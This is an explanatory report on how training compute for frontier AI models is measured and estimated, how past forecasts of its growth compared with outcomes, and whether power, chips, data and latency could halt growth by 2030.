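# Forecasting the growth of frontier AI training compute, and the chips, power, construction and labour that limit it

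## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train an AI model. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters until its predictions improve. Specialised chips do this arithmetic, with tens of thousands working at once for the largest models. The number of operations has become the usual measure of a training run's size. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Whether that pace can continue depends on how many chips manufacturers can make, how much electricity is available to run those chips, how fast builders can put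 up data centres, and whether there are enough skilled workers.

Training compute is useful to forecasters and regulators because a developer can estimate it before there is a finished model to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders such as cloud providers could check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks capability, though imperfectly. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to be better at predicting the next piece of text, but compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Pretraining, the first broad pass over a large dataset, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Post-training, which refines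 the resulting model, has since taken a larger share, about 20% for the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, according to Erben and colleagues. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release, and several laws, including the AI Act, use it to decide which models to regulate.

### The unit, and what goes into the count

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates of 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure is almost 10,000 times GPT-2's, or about four orders of magnitude (OOMs, each a factor of ten) larger.

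FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip or data centre performs each second, while FLOP measures the total number of operations. Repeating GPT-4's training run would take 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on any hardware, but faster hardware would finish it sooner. The original run took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta was fast enough for 23 such runs every month.

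Compute totals depend partly on counting conventions. Chips often multiply and add in one instruction, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. Some other authors count it as one, which halves their totals. Older papers sometimes use the petaFLOP-day, the work of a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, which is a little under 10^20 FLOP. A chip performs more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, but with less precision. Epoch AI and the European Commission both count every operation equally, so a developer that switches to a shorter format can record more FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

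Two correct estimates of a model's training compute can differ because they define training differently. Epoch AI counts the operations needed to train the final version of a model, excludes earlier experiments, and records fine-tuning separately. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses a broader definition for models that may fall under the AI Act's stricter rules. It includes fine-tuning and the generation of any non-public synthetic data used in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The definition excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one.

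### Estimating from the chips

One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Sources often give the number of chips and the duration as a single figure, such as chip-hours. If the number of chips changes during the run, the estimator applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. For Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and now a common yardstick, the Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, or close to 10^15. That is the speed for 16-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI assumes by default when a developer has not named one and the chip benefits from it.

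Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves, and it is usually the least certain input to a compute estimate. Runs fall short of peak speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips, and because not all of the work divides evenly among a chip's cores. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large runs. The evidence behind such figures is thin. Epoch AI studied 63 frontier models since 2018, defined as models in the top ten by training compute at their release, and only 22 had a utilisation estimate.

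Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s at 30% utilisation for 100 days. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the total would be 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

When a training speed has been measured, the estimate can use it instead of an assumed one. The Russian-language article *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia reached 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s while training a model on 12,288 of its newer GB300 chips. That is about 1.06 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, more than three times what the example above assumes for an H100. At that rate, the 12,288 chips would complete the example's run in about 230 days. Speed also depends on the job. In the same tests,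 using 512 chips, each chip reached 1,258 trillion FLOP/s when the model trained on passages of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 883 trillion when the passages ran to a million tokens.

### Estimating from the model

The other method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model's design requires. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual approximation is:

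training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token and makes its prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). For every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. If the developer goes through the dataset more than once, the tokens count again each time.

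A dense model with a trillion parameters and 43 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 4.3 × 10^13, or about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the 100,000-chip run above. The Commission gives the example of a smaller language model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which would need 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Mixture-of-experts models consist of many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them, so the formula should count only the active parameters. If a tenth of the parameters are active for any one token, using the total overstates the compute tenfold. The formula can also be inaccurate for small models. For the original 2017 transformer, from which today's language models descend, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Most of the difference comes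 from about 60 million parameters in lookup tables, which involve no arithmetic.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details for both methods, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures to regulators, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false declaration.

### How precise the estimates are

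A developer has all of these inputs, so the Commission expects its estimate to be accurate to within 30%. Outsiders rarely have them. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose parameter counts for their Fable, Mythos or GPT-5.5 models, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (August 2026). Most recent figures are therefore reconstructed from what companies have revealed about chips, spending or training time.

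When even that is missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute across models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Its final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. It tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, which get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering.

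The institute attaches a label to each estimate in its database. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true figure lies within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. A separate Epoch AI list of models above 10^25 FLOP has its own set of labels, and a few of its entries show how much the footing varies:

| Model (developer) | Estimate, FLOP | Basis | Label |
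|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement | High-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and dataset size | High-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Developer's remarks on cost | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |

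Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an example of the middle category. Anthropic's comments suggested that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, which equals about 16 months of growth at fivefold a year, so we cannot tell from the estimate whether the model was near the frontier of its day or more than a year behind it. Errors of this size matter a good deal for any claim about one model, including the claim that it is the largest, but less for the long-run trend, because the totals have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

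### The largest known run

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. Epoch's trends dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows no larger run.

The record figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $490 million. It started from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, relying largely on company statements that it describes as "often vague". In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo reported one such statement, that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as Grok 3 for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for reaching set goals.

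The figure of 246 million H100-hours is nearly the same as in the worked example of 100,000 chips running for 100 days. At 30% utilisation, those hours yield about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's total. To reach 5 × 10^26, the chips would have had to average about 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the range Epoch AI calls typical, though xAI could have reached it more easily by doing part of the work in a shorter, faster number format. The lead over Grok 3 is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and the difference is well within the error of either estimate.

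Larger runs have very likely taken place without anyone publishing enough detail to put them on the list. The biggest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 30% utilisation it could perform almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about eight times the Grok 4 estimate. Unofficial estimates put some 2026 models above 10^27 FLOP.

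## How projections are made and how earlier ones fared

Forecasters project training compute in three main ways. Trend extrapolation fits a line to past training runs and extends it. Decomposition divides past growth into its causes (more chips, longer runs and faster chips) and projects each cause separately. Capacity modelling starts from the number of chips manufacturers make and the money companies spend, then estimates how much of the resulting capacity will go to a single run. The three methods can give results for 2030 that differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because each holds a different quantity constant.

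### Extending the trend

The compute used for the largest models has grown by a roughly constant factor each year. The logarithm of compute therefore rises in something close to a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend:

log10(compute) = a + b × year

Here b is the growth in OOMs per year, and 10^b is the factor by which compute multiplies each year.

The forecaster first has to choose which models to include. Epoch AI uses language models that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were released, so a model stays in the sample after larger ones overtake it. The fitted trend for these models since 2020 is growth of 5x a year (0.7 OOMs), or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, five more years of growth at 5x would produce a training run of 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in July 2030. The figure would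 be 5 × 10^29 at 4x and 4 × 10^30 at 6x, a nearly eightfold range.

The choice of models affects the slope a good deal. In a May 2024 review of the trend, Epoch AI got all of these rates from one database:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x |
| Top ten by compute at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x |
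| Top ten, with both AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind, used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games to learn from. Including them makes growth before 2018 look faster and growth afterwards look slower, so Epoch AI prefers to leave them out. The choice matters over five years, because growth of 3.3x a year multiplies compute by about 390 and growth of 4.2x a year multiplies it by about 1,300. Compute for language models grew at 9.5x a year because they started small and were catching up with the largest models of other kinds. They caught up around 2020, when GPT-3 came out, and their growth then slowed.

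Epoch AI chose growth of 4–5x a year as the best summary. It checked this rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. At 4x a year, the largest run would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and at 5x it would have reached 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimated its compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate the rate, so this was not a true forecast. Grok 4 is a better test because it came out 14 months after the analysis. Its estimated compute falls within the same projection's range for July 2025, which is 3.6 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

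A fitted trend line uses only the date as input, so if chips run short or budgets stop growing, the forecast doesn't change until enough new models have come out to shift the line, which can take years. In 2024, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, but it could only place the change between October 2016 and August 2019. It tentatively suggested that before the slowdown, researchers had been running experiments much smaller than their hardware could support, and that growth became harder beyond about 10^22 FLOP because they then needed large dedicated clusters.

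Information on closed models has been limited since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have brought the largest training run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, and no published estimate of a known run comes close to that. Published estimates alone can't distinguish a real slowdown from a lack of disclosure.

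### Splitting growth into its parts

Decomposition starts from the hardware formula for training compute. If each factor in the formula grows at a steady rate, the growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to three of the factors, using models since 2018 that ranked in the top ten by compute at release:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
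| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

Multiplied together, the three growth rates give about 3.6x a year, while the training compute of these models grew by 4.2x a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. It knows the chip count for some models and the run length for others, so the three growth rates come from slightly different sets of models. When it kept only the models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.3x a year. Rising utilisation may have added about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had too few utilisation estimates to rely on that figure. The 4.2x total is lower than the current 5x trend partly because it covers models of every kind since 2018, while the 5x covers only language models since 2020.

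Splitting growth into factors this way lets a forecaster hold one factor constant and calculate how fast compute would grow from the others. For example, Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. If run length then stayed fixed while the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, compute growth would fall from 3.6x to 2.4x a year. Over three years, compute would rise 14-fold instead of 48-fold. The calculation goes wrong if the factors depend on each other. Developers could respond to the limit on run length by buying more chips, and the old growth rate for chips would then be too low.

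*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to the machines on which developers train their models. It used data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the top ten by speed when they began operating. The speed of these machines grew by 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by 1.6x a year. Their hardware cost rose by 1.9x a year and their power needs by 2.0x.

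Training compute grew by 4–5x a year while the machines grew by only 2.5x, partly because government machines held the average down. The speed of company-owned machines, measured in the fastest number format their chips support, grew by 3.0x a year. The speed that the largest training runs required grew by 3.4x, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Runs also became 1.4x longer each year, which together with the 3.0x growth in speed gives 4.2x growth in compute. The largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required, so the required speed could have grown faster than the machines' speed for some time.

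The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 MW of power. Pilz and colleagues extended each trend from there to June 2030 and projected 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. They thought power would be the hardest of the three to secure.

Such a machine would have a peak speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At the 40% utilisation that Pilz and colleagues assume, it would perform 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.9 × 10^29 in nine months. Extending the 5x trend gives 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP for the same summer, eight times what the machine could do in nine months. The two projections cannot both be right about a single machine, though a developer could close some of the gap by using shorter number formats, and more of it by training across several sites.

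So far the supercomputer projection has been too low. The leading machine was projected to have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and a million in June 2027, but Colossus 2 had 1.5 million by November 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have 3.7 million by January 2028, compared with a projected 3 million in June 2028. The comparison is rough because H100-equivalents are not a standard unit. Pilz and colleagues also had data on only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing machines could have shifted their trends.

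### Starting from chips and money

Capacity modelling starts from the supply of chips. The forecaster estimates how much computing power chip makers have sold, subtracts what is not yet installed, and works out how much of the rest each developer controls. The forecaster then assumes what share of a developer's chips goes to training, and what share of those goes to its largest run. Multiplying the computing power of the chips in that run by their utilisation and the run's duration gives its total compute.

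Epoch AI carried out the early steps for the end of 2025, estimating the world's working AI compute and OpenAI's share of it. Chip makers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 GW of data-centre power capacity, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. That put OpenAI's share at 10–15%. Epoch AI got a similar figure for OpenAI's compute by dividing the company's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible rental prices.

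The later steps involve more guesswork. If OpenAI had run a tenth of those chips for 100 days at 30% utilisation, the training run would have used 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP for half of the chips. An outsider who knows the exact number of chips can still misestimate the run's compute by a factor of five.

A forecaster projects growth in the world's supply of AI computing power by multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more computing speed every year. Together these give growth of about 2.5x a year, which matches the growth in quarterly sales of AI computing power since 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the improvement in price-performance since 2023 has come in spurts, as buyers moved to new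 generations of chips, and the longer-run rate is nearer 30% a year. At that rate supply would grow by 2.2x a year, and after five years annual sales would be about half what they would be at 2.5x. Spending is even harder to predict. Sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Unlike a fitted line, this method accounts for the fact that a developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power grew by about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing at 4x a year while the world's total grows at 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. In less than six years, they would need more chips than exist. Before then, their growth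 has to fall to the industry's rate, unless the industry speeds up. To sustain 4x a year at that stage, companies would have to more than double their capital expenditure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

### The forecasts of 2018 to 2022

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made deep learning popular. OpenAI's researchers thought this growth could continue for "several more years", because firms were designing chips specifically for AI and the hardware behind the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, against a worldwide hardware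 budget of $1 trillion a year. They also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more confident, telling a US House committee that he expected it to continue for five more years.

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest training runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend called for about ten. Had compute grown tenfold a year for five years from AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have reached 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-4, in 2023, used less than 1/700 of that, and even Grok 4 used only about 1/30. OpenAI had estimated its growth rate from only 15 systems, and AlphaGo Zero was an outlier near the end of the period, where outliers affect the fitted slope most. That outlier also helps explain why growth seemed to stall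 afterwards.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long anyone could afford to follow the OpenAI trend. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that the largest experiments would become ten times more expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, and specialised chips might extend this to ten. Carey presented these figures as upper bounds, and the trend ended well before any of them. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, about a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion limit for a private company.

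Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) tried to predict when AI would transform the economy and, as Epoch AI explains, treated compute as a key bottleneck. Cotra projected compute from spending and prices, assuming that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP. That gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The match involved some luck, since Grok 4 cost about half as much as Cotra expected and got about 2.5 times as much compute per dollar. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also rates the assumptions about spending and prices as close. It says the report's big mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

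Cotra's projection for the years after 2025 looks less accurate. In it, spending on the largest run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years. Together, these mean that training compute grows only 1.9x a year. The cost of the largest runs had been growing faster than that, by 2.4x a year since 2016, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Cotra's projection implies that the largest run of 2026 would use about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but unofficial estimates already put some of this year's models above 10^27.

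In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with the same title as OpenAI's post, Lohn and Musser (2022) predicted that growth would soon slow. They extended the 3.4-month doubling to show that it could not last. By the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. By June 2026 the largest run would cost more than the entire US GDP, or 11 months later if the price of compute halved every two years. They also wrote that the largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and that passing results between thousands of chips caused congestion, which they thought was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They expected the trend to break within two to three years and noted that it might already have done so, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied.

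Lohn and Musser were right that tenfold annual growth could not continue. But they underestimated how much compute could still grow when they concluded that future progress would rely more on better algorithms than on more compute. The largest known training run grew more than 1,600-fold in about five years, from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. Engineers managed the traffic between chips well enough for xAI to build a machine with 200,000 of them. Compute also became much cheaper. Lohn and Musser priced a run of about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP at over $450 million, and Grok 4 got nearly six times as much compute for about the same money. Their estimate for GPT-4 was closer. They expected it to need at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and it used roughly half of that.

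A month later, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) analysed a much larger sample of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute had doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 it doubled about every six months. In late 2015 companies began to train a separate group of much larger models, starting with AlphaGo, and compute for these doubled only about every ten months. On this reading, OpenAI and Lyzhov had reached opposite conclusions because each had fitted a single trend to a few models from two different groups.

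Later data supported the six-month doubling time but not the ten-month one. Sevilla and colleagues had based the ten-month figure on only 16 large-scale models, chosen by intuition, and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as much data. It replaced the large-scale category with models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, and found that frontier compute had been doubling about every six months since 2018.

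Epoch AI also made an explicit projection from the 2022 data. It assumed that growth would gradually slow from doubling every six months to a pace close to Moore's law, and it gave a 75% weight to scenarios in which the fast growth lasted about eight more years. Its 10,000 simulated paths gave a range of 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest run of 2025. Grok 4 used more than three times the top of that range and has reached the bottom of the range for 2030, 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had described the results as projections of past trends, not as its best guess about the future.

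Four of these forecasts are specific enough to compare on a single date. The table extends each one to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4:

| Forecast | Largest run implied for July 2025, FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018), tenfold growth from AlphaGo Zero | 9 × 10^30 | 18,000 times higher |
| Cotra (2020) | 4 × 10^26 | 20% lower |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022), ten-month doubling | 1.4 × 10^25 | 35 times lower |
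| Epoch AI (2022), median projection | 7.9 × 10^25 | 6 times lower |

The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain, so Cotra's 20% miss means little, and Epoch AI's sixfold miss is a less clear failure than it looks. The other two misses are far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Both came from lines fitted to 15 or 16 models and extended for years beyond the data. The affordability arguments of Carey and of Lohn and Musser avoided that mistake, but they could only show when rapid growth would become impossible. Growth slowed long before then for other reasons. In 2024 Epoch AI tried a more direct approach, estimating the largest training run that the supply of chips, power and data could support by 2030.

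## The case that growth continues to 2030

Training compute has grown by about 4x a year since 2010. People who expect this to continue to 2030 argue that no physical shortage will stop it before then, and that the largest developers are already buying chips and data-centre space about as fast as the trend requires. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, makes the argument about physical shortages in the most detail.

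The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at 4x a year would bring them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI asked whether power, chips, training data or latency (the delay in passing information between chips) would rule out a run of that size. For each one, it estimated how much would be available to a single developer in 2030 and converted the answer to FLOP. Most of the inputs were ranges, which it combined in a simulation. The lowest of the four limits determines the largest feasible run.

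| Constraint | Assumed for one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

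### Power and chips

To estimate the power that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by then, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

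US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would have 90 GW by 2030. Epoch AI set aside 60 GW for uses other than AI. Of the remaining 30 GW, the best-supplied company might hold a third and use 80% of that for one training run, or 8 GW. Other plausible growth rates and shares give 2 to 45 GW. Epoch AI thought a single campus could have up to 5 GW, so most of this range would require training one model across several sites.

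The 6 GW figure also depends on longer training runs. Epoch AI's September 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, cited reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If runs stay about as long as Llama's 72 days, the same compute requires about 17 GW, which is still within the estimated range of supply but twice the central estimate.

Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year. It expected the main limits to be advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory dies into one chip) and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor). It also assumed that one developer would have 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of them for training. In the median case, the largest run would use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

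The 80% figure comes from a simple model of a growing company. If training compute quadruples every year, and serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, then serving uses about a quarter as much compute as this year's training. In practice, training has received a smaller share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and the research and development half had to cover experiments as well as final training runs. If the largest run got 20% of a developer's chips instead of 80%, the median chip estimate would fall to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, just enough for the 4x trend.

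### Data

The data limit follows from a rule about how to spend compute efficiently. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, named after a DeepMind language model, a developer should increase a model's parameters and its training tokens in the same proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Combining this with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives:

training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

Ten times as much data supports a hundred times as much compute. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, while the largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion.

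Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, and that this would grow by half by 2030. The 2030 stock would support about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, slightly less than the trend requires. Images and video could make up the difference. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI guessed that each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. Its sources supported values from 2 to 290 tokens, which is one reason the data estimate spans more than three orders of magnitude. The high end assumes that developers start with six quadrillion tokens of text and visual data, that this stock doubles by 2030, and that they discard 80% of it as low quality and train on the rest ten times.

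The amount of text worth training on may be much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the stock of high-quality public text at about 10^13 tokens. By the formula above, that would support a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 17 times as much, so developers have evidently found other material or other ways to use the compute.

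Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, works best where answers are easy to check. A model proposes many solutions to a maths or programming problem, software keeps the correct ones, and the next model trains on them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, for DeepSeek's R1, tens of millions of tokens of human-written material led to trillions of tokens of generated training data. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that public human-written text could run out before 2027, but that data as a whole would last until 2030.

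Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its 2024 estimate because the evidence was mixed. Models that train too heavily on generated text can get worse, a problem known as model collapse, and nobody had publicly shown that the approach worked for pretraining at the largest scale. In one rough calculation by Epoch AI, generating the data for a new model would also use about as much compute as training it, which would double the total. The European Commission counts compute used to generate non-public synthetic data towards a model's training compute, so a shortage of human data could raise the model's official total.

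### Latency

Some steps in training have to happen one after another, however many chips a developer owns. The developer splits the data into batches and updates the model's parameters after each batch. Chips can process all the tokens in a batch at once, but the batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards, and the next update has to wait for it. This sets a minimum duration:

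training time ≥ number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the minimum rises with scale.

Each batch passes through a layer twice, with four matrix multiplications in sequence each time. Epoch AI estimated that, within one server, each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds and sharing the result between chips takes 9.2, for a total of about 110 microseconds per layer. In the largest clusters, chips also exchange results between servers, which raises the delay per layer to about 400 microseconds. With that delay, a nine-month run using batches of 60 million tokens, the size rumoured for GPT-4, could reach about 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

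Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens do little to improve each update. Nobody knows exactly how that size grows with model size. Allowing for this uncertainty, Epoch AI put the latency limit at 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP, at least 15 times the run that the 4x trend implies for 2030. Bigger servers and more direct connections between them could raise the limit further.

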